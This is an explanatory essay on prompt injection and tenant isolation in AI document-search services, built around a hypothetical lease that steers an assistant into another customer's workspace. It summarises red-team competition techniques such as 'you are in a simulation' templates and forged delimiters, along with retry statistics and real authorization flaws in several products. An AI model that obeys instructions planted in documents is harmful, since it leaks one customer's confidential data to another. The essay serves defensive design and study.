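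Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger set of attacks. A large set may contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words. The competition data also had some repetition. One template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

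Marking means changing retrieved text so that the model can recognise it. Code can put delimiters around each passage, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole passage. The developer's instructions then tell the model to treat anything in that form only as information. An attacker can imitate the markers. Fake delimiters and fake messages from the user or assistant were among the techniques in the competition that carried over best from one model to another. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks of these kinds across all the models, they worked about 30% of the time. A developer can stop the crudest forgeries by stripping delimiters from incoming text or choosing a new random marker for every request. The model may still follow an instruction it has correctly recognised as part of a document.

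An injection classifier is a separate model that reads a passage, or a tool call the assistant has just written, and estimates the probability that someone has tampered with it. The service blocks text that scores above a threshold set by the provider. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of malicious leases and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one lease in 10,000 is malicious. In 10,000 uploads, it will flag about 100 honest leases along with the malicious one. Customers will complain about the false alarms, and the provider will be tempted to raise the threshold, which would let more attacks through.

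Published results for all these defences depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about them. A new defence may block every old attack it is tested against. But Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. In their own data, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A test set made mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

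### Could the model keep tenants apart?

The usual argument is that a model cannot be the boundary between tenants, because it reads data and instructions together, no training brings its errors to zero, and attackers can retry. If the provider of the contract service relies on a well-trained model never to search Birch's workspace during a job for Alder, an attack will therefore eventually succeed.

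Few specialists dispute that the model reads everything together. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, an open project that publishes widely used security guidance, made the same point at a conference in June 2026. On its own, this proves only that the model can make mistakes, because people also receive facts and requests in the same letter and usually know which requests to ignore.

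The claim that no training brings errors to zero is harder to prove. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there may never be a complete fix, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted the same. But these are expert predictions about future models, and error rates have been falling quickly. For this argument, it is enough that no provider can show its model's error rate to be zero. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 129 browser scenarios without a failure, a model could still fail in up to about 2.3% of similar ones.

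A larger test still leaves some risk. Willison (2026) discussed an email assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 that had kept its secret through 6,000 extraction attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of what attackers can do, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. Willison agreed that training was making attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. A leak between tenants is irreversible because once Alder has seen Birch's rent, Birch can't undo the disclosure.

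As for retries, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about the same chance, so at OpenAI's 0.21% the attacker needs about 476. One landlord might take years to send that many leases, but the provider receives documents from everyone who deals with any of its customers, and all of their attempts add to its risk.

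The obvious objection is that attempts aren't independent. The published figures let us check this, by comparing the measured success rate after several attempts with the rate that the formula predicts from a single attempt:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
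| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The formula overestimates every time, slightly for 15 attempts and clearly for 200. One likely reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose attacks work a tenth of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the others. The average is 0.5%, but after 200 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only about 5% of them. The competition shows a similar pattern. With about 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios, a uniform rate of 0.5% should have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in about 30 of them, and participants broke it in 13. (They didn't spread their attempts evenly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

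One successful attack can also make later ones more likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a working text therefore no longer has only a 0.5% chance per attempt. This makes the 63% a poor forecast for any particular service. The real figure may be close to zero if the service's assistant is hard to attack, or close to 100% if someone already has a working text, and the provider has no good way of knowing which.

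The provider might notice 200 attempts if they all came from one account within an hour. But a model that ignores the landlord's instructions writes a normal summary, so a failed attempt may leave nothing unusual in the logs. The attacker can also practise elsewhere, either on a copy of the same commercial model or with harmless instructions in their own workspace, and send Alder only a text that works. The provider could reliably detect the attack by raising an alarm whenever a job for Alder searches Birch's workspace. But code that can detect the wrong workspace can also refuse the search on the first attempt, so keeping the workspaces separate would no longer depend on the model.

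The conclusion holds despite both objections, although the evidence does not show that "an attack will eventually succeed". A provider that relies on the model accepts a risk it cannot measure, when it could use ordinary code to compare two identifiers. That code may contain a bug, but the wording of a lease cannot change whether "alder" equals "birch", and once developers fix the bug, it stays fixed for every later document.

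Many of the people who build and test these models recommend the same division of labour. Dziemian and co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for defences in the system's design in addition to training. Fogel wants companies to concentrate on limiting what a hijacked agent can do, for instance with credentials that expire quickly. He warns that lists of approved actions can fail, because in some attacks every command the agent needed was already on the list. The landlord's attack also uses an action the assistant is meant to perform, searching contracts, so a list that approved the search tool without restricting which workspace it could search would allow the attack.

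Better training is still useful because it protects Alder's own data from queries steered by a retrieved document, where code often cannot distinguish a strange search from a useful one. It also helps with users, such as the accountant, who are allowed to enter both workspaces.

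## Why search relevance is not permission

A service can leak Birch's rent to Alder even without an attacker. Suppose both companies' warehouse leases follow the same standard form, and the developers have left the tenant filter off one search. An Alder employee asks the chat assistant when the rent goes up. Birch's rent clause matches that question as well as Alder's does, and it may score higher if the employee uses a phrase from Birch's lease. The search engine returns the closest passages, as its designers intended, and Birch's rent enters Alder's prompt.

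### The two conditions of a secure search

Arceo and Narsing describe this as a gap between relevance and authorisation. Let D be all the documents in a shared index, q the question, u the user and θ the score that a match has to exceed. P is the policy, which permits or denies user u access to document d. A secure search returns only

$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u, d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

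A document therefore has to match the question, and the policy has to permit this user to read it.

A search engine that ranks by similarity measures only relevance, because its scores don't depend on who is asking. Developers can't fix this by raising the score threshold. If Birch's clause scores 0.82 and Alder's scores 0.80, any threshold that keeps Alder's clause also keeps Birch's. A better embedding model doesn't help either, because Birch's clause is relevant. Keyword search has the same problem, as do hybrid systems that combine both methods and re-sort the results.

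### The test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing measured how much the difference between relevance and permission matters. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each one 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in subject. They built four versions of the system. The search was either filtered by the user's permissions or unfiltered, and the loop between the model and its tools ran either in the user's application or on the provider's server.

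Each version received 300 ordinary queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 injection probes. In a cross-tenant probe, a user from one tenant asked for another's documents, for instance a finance user looking for engineering files. The injection probes tried to override the system's instructions, impersonate someone with a different role, exploit debugging features or manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any passage that the user had no right to see.

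Unfiltered search leaked in 98% to 100% of the cross-tenant probes. It also leaked in 72 of the 90 injection probes (80%) when the user's application ran the loop, and in 56 (62%) when the server did. Filtered search leaked in none of them.

The first figure is unsurprising, since the probes asked for documents that were in the index and an unfiltered search doesn't check who owns them. More interestingly, the injection probes did worse than plain questions. Arceo and Narsing attribute their leaks to ordinary relevance ranking, so the injections don't seem to have added anything, and an attacker can get another tenant's documents from an unfiltered index with a plain question.

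In a separate test, the researchers used artificial vectors in which different tenants' passages had a similarity of about 0.95. Unfiltered search leaked in 52% of queries. The right passage was always among the five results, but its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by its position) was only 0.700. With a filter or a separate index for each tenant, the right passage always came first, giving a mean reciprocal rank of 1.000. Another tenant's passage must therefore have outranked the right one in more than a third of the unfiltered queries.

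The paper also reports that the filter more than doubled precision, the share of results that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. The improvement is probably smaller than it seems, because separate indexes also gave 0.200, so the filter may have raised precision only by returning fewer than five results.

The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 of those, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so no user would notice the delay.

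Running the loop on the server slowed the system much more, adding about three seconds per question and roughly halving the number of queries the server handled per second at high load. The researchers still recommend it where tenants don't trust each other, because a compromised application on the user's side can skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. The contract service's background job already runs on the provider's servers, so only the filter would add overhead there.

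### Filtering during and after search

Comparing a question with every passage in a large index is too slow, so many search engines use a graph method called HNSW, which links each passage to similar ones. The search follows these links to passages closer to the question and keeps a list of the best ones found so far. The results are approximate, so engineers measure *recall*, the share of the true best matches that the search finds.

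Filtering during the search means the engine checks each passage's tenant label before adding it to the results. The engine may still pass through Birch's passages on the way to Alder's, but they don't take up space there. Filtering after the search means the engine finds the best matches from all tenants, and code then discards those that belong to other tenants. Both methods keep Birch's passages out of the prompt if the labels and the tenant value are right, but filtering after the search can lose Alder's own documents.

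Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with sqlite-vec, a small search engine that couldn't filter during the search. Their system fetched 25 passages, filtered them and kept up to five:

| Passages in the index | Recall of the top five | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

From 1,000 passages upwards, recall falls in exact proportion to the size of the index. This can happen when a tenant owns only a small share of the passages that closely match a question. If it owns 1% of them, 25 fetched results contain 0.25 of its passages on average, and the chance that they contain none is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. In most searches, the assistant would tell an Alder employee that it had found no lease.

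Fetching more results doesn't reliably fix this. If 1% of results are permitted, the engine has to fetch 5 / 0.01 = 500 to get five permitted results on average, and it will still get fewer than five about 44% of the time. The provider would also need to know each tenant's share of the results in advance, and that share varies with the question. Another customer can reduce it, deliberately or not, by uploading many documents on the same subject.

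Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend engines that filter during the search, naming pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. This is only partly right for pgvector, an extension to the PostgreSQL database. The pgvector documentation, reproduced in pgEdge's *Filtering*, states that with an approximate index, the filter runs after the index scan. If a condition matches 10% of rows and the scan returns the default 40, about four remain after filtering. Newer versions can optionally continue the scan until it finds enough rows or reaches a limit, as described in pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*. *VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered search, points out that such a scan can stop too early, because the first five permitted passages it finds may not be the five closest.

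Filtering during the search doesn't guarantee good results either. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, compared three systems on film descriptions and reviews. Strict filters lowered recall whether the system applied them before or after searching the index. Milvus performed best because it can switch to comparing the question with every permitted item. pgvector often used an approximate scan when an exact one would have found everything in about the same time. The filters in these tests were numerical, such as a minimum rating, so the results may differ for tenant labels.

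Very small tenants are the hardest case for approximate search. In tests in *RACORN* (2026), two methods that filter during the search never reached a recall of 0.9 when 1% of items matched the filter, and their recall stayed below 0.03 when 0.1% matched. At 0.1%, the fastest approach was to select the permitted items first and compare the question with all of them, which was 6 to 238 times faster than the paper's own method at a recall of 0.9.

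This suits a service with many customers. If 1,000 tenants each own 1,000 of the service's million passages, a search for one tenant only has to compare the question with 1,000 vectors, which a computer can do almost instantly. *RACORN*'s result assumes that the engine already has the list of permitted items. That list is easy to prepare for a tenant because every search for Alder uses the same condition. The database can store each tenant's passages together, as the pgvector documentation suggests for filters with many different values.

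### What the zero depends on

Arceo and Narsing guarantee zero leakage through search for any query, provided four assumptions hold. The filter runs before the model receives anything, so it doesn't matter how persuasive an injection is or that the researchers used an old model, GPT-4o mini. The probes could only have revealed a bug in the code, and 90 probes without a leak can't rule out a rare one.

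The first assumption, that each token maps to the right tenant, was true by construction in the experiment because a mock login service did the mapping. It doesn't hold for the contract service, whose background job has no such token. Once the landlord's lease has made the model write "birch" as the tenant value, even a perfect filter returns Birch's passages. Adding the filter could therefore leave the service just as vulnerable, unless the developers also changed where the tenant value comes from.

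The experiment doesn't include a landlord either. Its threat model lists a malicious tenant who writes crafted queries, a compromised application on the user's side and a faulty tool. The injection probes came from the malicious tenant, so they were direct prompt injections rather than instructions in a planted document. The filter removes the same passages whoever wrote the query, but the probes didn't test whether a document could change the workspace in a later tool call, and they didn't include any writes.

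Another assumption is that nobody can alter the ownership labels after upload. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* shows how labels can be wrong from the start. In its design, a program labels each document according to the folder it arrives in, so a document uploaded to the wrong folder gets the wrong label. AWS therefore restricts who can upload to each folder. It also warns that a document indexed without a label could bypass the filters, and gives sample code meant to leave such documents out. But the code removes items from a list while looping over it, which makes the loop skip the item after each one removed, so the second of two adjacent unlabelled documents stays in.

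*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) traces leaks between tenants to the use of a specialised vector database as the only data layer. Budigi and Sirigiri stored vectors and ordinary records together in PostgreSQL and report that cross-tenant leakage disappeared in a test with 50,000 documents. Searches restricted to one tenant took 74% less time than in the conventional arrangement. Storing the data together removes the delay in copying changes between systems, but each query must still specify the right tenant.

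Arceo and Narsing also assume that the search engine applies the filter correctly. In March 2026, this assumption failed for Spring AI, a widely available framework. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), the framework inserted users' filter values into a query without escaping special characters, so a logged-in user could change the query's logic and read documents the filter should have excluded, including other tenants' documents. Spring fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3.

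The same kind of flaw could arise when the model writes part of a filter and code adds the tenant condition afterwards. If the code joins the two parts as text, a value in the model's part may cancel the tenant condition. The code has to pass the parts as separate, structured conditions, much as parameterised queries do in SQL.

### Separate stores in the Burn-After-Use study

Giving each tenant its own store removes the need for a tenant filter. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of three departments its own store and its own model instance. They then asked each department's assistant about another department's confidential documents, such as the salaries in human resources.

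In the reported tests, no prompt extracted another department's data, but the number of prompts was not given. The result is little evidence of how well the models resist manipulation, because each model could reach only its own department's documents.

Their headline figure, a 92% defence success rate, comes from 55 tests of the infrastructure and excludes prompt attacks. In 35 of the tests, attackers tried to guess or steal database credentials, and they got into two databases. The other 20 checked log entries visible to a tenant, and two of those entries contained leaked information. This figure and Arceo and Narsing's zero can't be used to rank the two designs, because the zero counts passages that a search returned and the 92% covers credential attacks and log leaks.

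The failures do show where separate stores remain weak. A stolen credential gives access to the whole store, and a shared log can leak data between tenants even when nothing else is shared. The contract service's background account is an extreme case of the credential problem because it legitimately has access to every workspace. If the provider moved Birch's contracts to their own database and gave the same account access to it, the landlord's attack would still work.

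### What cloud providers recommend

AWS's guidance on the folder design describes metadata filters as logical isolation, suitable for departments within one company but "not a substitute for hard tenant isolation" in a SaaS product. If the code that builds the filter fails and still lets requests through, it exposes every customer's documents. When customers need a compliance boundary between them, AWS advises giving each one a separate knowledge base and having the cloud platform enforce the access rules.

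For services with many end users, another article by AWS staff, *Build multi-tenant agentic chat applications on enterprise data with Amazon Bedrock* (reposted by HKU SPACE), instead recommends one shared knowledge base, because separate ones run into account limits, cost money even when idle and take time to create at sign-up. This conflicts only partly with the first article's advice, because the second article mostly treats each user as a tenant and accepts separate knowledge bases for a few large customers with strict requirements. Alder and Birch are companies with confidential contracts, so the first article's advice fits them better, though a provider with thousands of such customers will run into the problems that the second describes.

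The second article also covers a risk specific to assistants. An agent may split one question into several searches, and each one must carry the tenant filter. The knowledge base can infer a filter from the wording of a question. The article calls this inferred filter "a relevance feature, not an access control." Its example builds the real filter from the user's verified token, then checks the results again and discards any passage with the wrong owner.

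Microsoft's *Design patterns for multitenant SaaS applications and Azure AI Search* describes four arrangements: a search service for each tenant, an index for each tenant within a shared service, a mixture of the two, and one index shared by all tenants. It warns that in a shared index, other tenants' documents can affect relevance scores even when the filter works. Keyword search usually gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole index. If Birch uploads hundreds of documents about mezzanine floors, the word "mezzanine" counts for less in Alder's searches. Alder sees none of Birch's text, but Birch's uploads may change the order of Alder's results.

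Microsoft has also changed its advice on separate indexes. An older version of Microsoft's page stated that tenants achieve isolation because every request goes to a particular index. The current version states that the index name "isn't an authorization boundary" and tells developers to derive it from the authenticated user. The correction matters because a caller who can choose the index can choose somebody else's. The effect of a missing or wrong tenant value depends on the credential as much as on the index:

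| Arrangement | Search with no tenant value | Search for Alder with Birch's value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes, a credential for each | Fails | Fails, because Alder's credential doesn't open Birch's index |
| Separate indexes, one credential for all | Fails | Returns Birch's passages |
| Shared index, filter built by the application | May return every tenant's passages | Returns Birch's passages |
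| Shared index, filter derived by the engine from the user's token | Returns only public documents | Not possible unless the token is wrong |

The last row describes a preview feature of Azure AI Search in which the application sends the user's token with the query. According to Microsoft's documentation, a search without the token returns only documents that are open to everyone. If a developer forgets the token, users get too few results and somebody will soon report the problem. A forgotten filter in an ordinary shared index is harder to notice, because the extra results it lets through may look normal.

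## When a backend trusts the workspace identifier it receives

Even a perfect filter returns Birch's passages when it receives Birch's identifier, so the backend has to check whether the caller is allowed to use that identifier. The contract service's backend cannot do this. Several real products had similar gaps in 2025 and 2026, though not always at the same point.

### Naming a tenant and proving a right to it

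A workspace identifier specifies which workspace a request is for, and any caller can supply one. A credential, such as a session token, is evidence of who the caller is. To decide whether to allow a request, the backend needs the identifier, the credential and the identity of the requested record's owner.

For a caller who works for one tenant, a request is safe if three values agree:

$$T(\text{caller}) = T(\text{request}) = T(\text{record})$$

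T(caller) is the tenant that the credential establishes, T(request) is the workspace identifier in the request, and T(record) is the owner's label on the stored record. In the contract service, T(caller) is missing because the service account belongs to no tenant. In the landlord's attack, T(request) and T(record) are both "birch".

### Hardy's compiler

This problem is much older than AI assistants. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

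Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file, and it would write debugging information there. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff made the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

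The billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. The user who started it lent it permission to write to the user's files, and Tymshare had given it permission to write in SYSX. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging information and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

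The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, since some users might have legitimate access to files there. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Telling the contract assistant never to search Birch's workspace would cause a similar problem, because the assistant should search there when Birch uploads a lease.

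Hardy also points out that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its new permission. The contract service's search tool could have a similar history. While each job ran with one customer's permissions, a wrong workspace argument only caused an error. The tool became dangerous once the developers ran it under an account that could open every workspace, and a review of the tool's code would not have found that change.

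Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities to use. A request to open the billing file with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and permissions covered more than files. The contract service would need a separate authority for every customer.

Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to give. Hardy worked for a company whose operating system used this principle, so he wasn't a neutral judge. A credential that opens only Alder's workspace works similarly.

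### Broken object-level authorization

Web developers know a closely related mistake as *broken object-level authorization*, or BOLA, in which a program receives the identifier of an object, such as an invoice or a lease, and reads or changes it without checking whether the caller may do so. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a shop owner who changes "shop1" to "shop2" in a web address and receives the other shop's financial information.

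OWASP considers this mistake very common in APIs. Its *API1:2023* (Broken Object Level Authorization) explains that servers usually don't keep full track of what each client is doing, and rely on the identifiers the client sends to decide which object to open. The mistake is possible with any kind of identifier, including long random ones, so every function that accepts an identifier and acts on the object needs its own authorization check.

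MITRE's *CWE-639*, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", describes much the same problem. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the types of mistake that make software vulnerable. The key is the value that identifies a record, not an encryption key. In the entry's example, a web page lists a user's own invoices, and the program fetches whichever one the user selects. The program uses a parameterised query, so an attacker can't inject a database command. But it never checks who owns the invoice, so an attacker can send an invoice number that isn't on the list and receive somebody else's invoice.

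Better models are unlikely to solve the problem of cross-tenant access. The program in this example already has the separation of instructions and data that language models lack, and it still returns another tenant's invoice.

The invoice program is also a confused deputy, because its database account can read every invoice and the user's account can't. A provider can address the missing check, which is the focus of CWE-639, by comparing the owner of each record with the caller. It can also address the excess authority, which is the focus of Hardy's analysis, by running the program on an account that has no access to other people's records.

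MITRE lists CWE-639 among the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2025. In mid-2026, 5,741 entries in the vulnerability database run by GCVE referred to it. This shows that the mistake is common, but the count is rough because people classify similar flaws differently. Two of the AI cases below are officially classified under other headings.

### Grackle, PraisonAI and n8n-MCP

Grackle lets AI agents store and search shared knowledge. An operator can give an agent a token that limits it to one workspace. According to GitHub's *@grackle-ai/mcp has a workspace authorization bypass in its knowledge_search MCP tool* (2026), the tools for searching and retrieving this knowledge accepted any workspace identifier as an argument. The code behind them never received the information from the agent's token, so it couldn't check the identifier against the agent's permitted workspace. An agent restricted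 to one workspace could therefore read another's data by supplying that workspace's identifier.

The tool for creating new entries, in the same file, already handled this correctly by replacing the workspace identifier the agent sent with the one from its token. Version 0.70.2, released in March 2026, does the same in the other two tools.

The corrected code still has a weak point. It takes the workspace from the token only if the token marks the agent as restricted. Otherwise it uses the identifier in the request, even when it has received no information about the caller. If a developer copies the line into a new tool and again forgets to pass on that information, the tool will accept any workspace. It would be safer to refuse requests that arrive without it.

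Of the cases here, grackle's is the closest to the contract service, because a model writes the tool call and the software accepts the workspace named in it. The consequences may be milder, because the agents in GitHub's advisory work on different code repositories. Those repositories can all belong to one company, so a leak between workspaces isn't always a leak between tenants.

PraisonAI Platform, which manages teams of AI agents, checked workspace access incompletely. CVE, the main public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, describes the flaw in *PraisonAI Platform workspace-scoped routes allow cross-workspace object access by global object ID* (2026). The platform's web addresses contain a workspace identifier followed by the identifier of an object, such as a project or a comment. The software checked that the caller belonged to the workspace in the address, but then fetched the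 object by its own identifier without checking that it was in that workspace. An attacker could combine their own workspace identifier with the identifier of a victim's object, and then read, change or delete the object.

The object identifiers were long and random, so an attacker first had to find one. Getting an account was easier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47407* (2026) notes that anyone who could reach the server could register without confirming an email address. It also describes a second flaw that let ordinary workspace members make themselves owners, because the functions for managing members required only the lowest role by default. Version 0.1.4 fixed both flaws.

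A simple version of the check at the tool call would also fail if the backend had the same flaw as PraisonAI. Suppose the contract service's orchestration layer confirms that every call contains the workspace "alder", and the landlord's lease gets the model to write "alder" with the number of one of Birch's records. The call passes the check, but a backend that looks up records by number alone will open Birch's record. The backend has to search for a record that has this number and belongs to Alder, so that the search returns nothing when the two don't match.

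n8n-MCP connects AI assistants to n8n, a tool for automating business processes, and keeps backups of earlier versions of each customer's workflows. CVE's *n8n-MCP* (2026) reports that when one server handled several tenants, it didn't separate these backups by tenant, so any logged-in tenant could read or delete the others' backups. Some contained authorization headers, which often hold credentials for other services, so a leak could have exposed those services too. Version 2.56.1 fixed the flaw.

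The contract service also keeps copies of its leases in several places, including search index passages, unfinished drafts, backups and perhaps the logs of what the model read. Each copy needs the tenant's label, and each function that opens a copy needs to check that label. Developers can easily miss a missing label or check, because the workflows customers use every day may keep tenants separate even when the copies do not.

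PraisonAI and n8n-MCP also show that an attacker can alter another tenant's records without moving any information between tenants. An attacker could delete Birch's backups, for example, without learning anything from them.

### An email address as identity

In the next case, the software misidentified the caller. Companies use ServiceNow's platform to run IT support and other internal processes. Employees can talk to its chatbot through outside chat programs such as Slack. The chat program proves its own identity to ServiceNow with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person in the chat to their ServiceNow account.

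The security company AppOmni found two mistakes in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents, and named the combination BodySnatcher. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who obtained it could contact any customer's chatbot. The software also linked a person to an account by email address alone. An attacker who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or a second login step.

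An email address identifies a person and a workspace identifier identifies a tenant, but neither proves that a request comes from whoever it names. The system did not check that the person in the chat controlled the account. AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the user's phone, when a chat account is linked. Using a separate secret for each customer would also have limited the damage if one leaked.

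AppOmni considered the two mistakes a fairly small risk without an AI agent. An attacker could have sent a fraudulent request to the support staff in someone else's name, but could not have seen the reply. The flaw became critical because ServiceNow supplied its customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, used this agent to create an administrator account. He told TechInformed that "the more AI agents a company has built" for sensitive actions, the more an attacker can do. He also warned that the conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user.

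AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and removed the example agent. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far, though it is judging its own discovery. *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), the CVE entry that ServiceNow submitted, is more restrained. It says that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do, but it still rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

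A tenant check would not have protected ServiceNow's customers, because once the software accepts the attacker as Birch's administrator, T(caller) is "birch" and every later comparison passes.

### Asana's leak without an attacker

For about a month in May and June 2025, Asana's new connector may have shown customers' data to other organisations, although nobody had attacked the company. The connector let customers ask about their projects and manage tasks from AI applications such as ChatGPT.

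Asana has said little about the cause. In a quarterly filing, it reported "a flaw in the implementation" of the feature that had potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. It told customers, in a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), that the incident was "not a result of a hack or malicious activity" and that the exposure stayed within the permissions of the person using the connector. The second claim is hard to reconcile with access to another company's data unless the software applied those permissions wrongly.

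TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that about 1,000 customers were affected, citing a statement Asana gave to the news site BleepingComputer. That was less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. Only customers who had chosen to use the connector were at risk.

Asana took the connector offline soon after it found the bug in early June. For the next eleven days its public status page mentioned only maintenance, according to IsDown's copy of the notices, *Outage in Asana* (2025). On 16 June Asana acknowledged a bug on the page and notified the customers who might be affected. The connector returned a day later, and every customer had to reconnect it by hand.

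There is no evidence that anyone misused the bug or saw another company's data. But Asana asked customers to look through what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it apparently couldn't rule out exposure.

Some outsiders have been more specific than Asana. The security company Adversa AI states that the connector stored answers for reuse and gave one organisation's answers to another without rechecking the tenant, which it calls a confused deputy bug. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, describes the cause only as "a logic flaw". Jessica Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, and neither the filing nor the status notices mention stored answers.

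Adversa AI's explanation is a plausible guess. Programs often save the answer to a common request to avoid computing it again. If a developer files the saved answer under the question alone, an Alder employee who asks for "all overdue tasks" may get the list that the program prepared for Birch, even though all the identifiers in the request would be right. But several other bugs would produce the same visible result, so the Asana incident can't count as a case of a backend trusting the wrong workspace identifier. The incident does show that customers can put each other's data at risk by asking an assistant ordinary questions.

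### Microsoft's Entra ID flaw

The most serious recent example of a trusted tenant value comes from Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins, and didn't involve AI. Each organisation that uses Entra ID has its own tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (dirkjanm) describes how a security researcher found a way in July 2025 to enter other organisations' tenants as an administrator.

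Microsoft's services sometimes have to act for a user. For example, Exchange, its email service, may need to look someone up in a company's directory. To do this, Exchange could get an *actor token*, signed by Microsoft's token service, that stated which tenant it was for. Exchange then put the actor token inside a second token, which was unsigned and specified the user to act for and the tenant to act in.

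The researcher took an actor token from one test tenant and changed the tenant in the outer token to another. The researcher expected a refusal but got an error message that the user didn't exist. The directory service had apparently accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When the researcher used the identifier of a real user in that tenant, the service returned the tenant's data.

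The service, the old Azure AD Graph API, checked the signature on the inner token but never compared that token's tenant with the one in the outer token. An attacker who impersonated an administrator could have changed almost anything in the victim's tenant. The attack required a tenant identifier, which is public, and a valid user identifier, which a program could find within minutes or hours because user identifiers increase in sequence. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs.

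dirkjanm tried the technique only on test tenants, but believes it would have worked on every tenant except perhaps those in separate government clouds. Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide within three days of the report and found no sign of abuse in its own records. In August it also stopped customers' applications from getting actor tokens for this service. CVE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.

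### What prompt injection adds

None of these cases needed prompt injection:

| Case | What the software relied on | Missing check | Fixed | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grackle | Workspace in the tool call | Agent's workspace against the one in the call | Version 0.70.2 | Not needed, but could supply the workspace |
| PraisonAI | Object identifier in the address | Object's workspace against the one in the address | Version 0.1.4 | Not needed |
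| n8n-MCP | A tenant's login | Backup's tenant against the caller's | Version 2.56.1 | Not needed |
| BodySnatcher | Shared secret and email address | Proof that the sender controls the account | October 2025 | None, since the attacker instructed the agent directly |
| Asana | Not public | Not public | June 2025 | None, and no attacker |
| Entra ID | Tenant in an unsigned token | Tenant in the signed token against the unsigned one | July 2025 | None, and no AI |

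A provider could therefore have any of these flaws even with a model that never follows injected text. In the PraisonAI case, the attacker sends requests straight to the server without involving a model.

But injection lets more people exploit such a flaw. In the contract service, anyone who can send a customer a document can trigger a mistake that otherwise only the provider's own programmers could have triggered.

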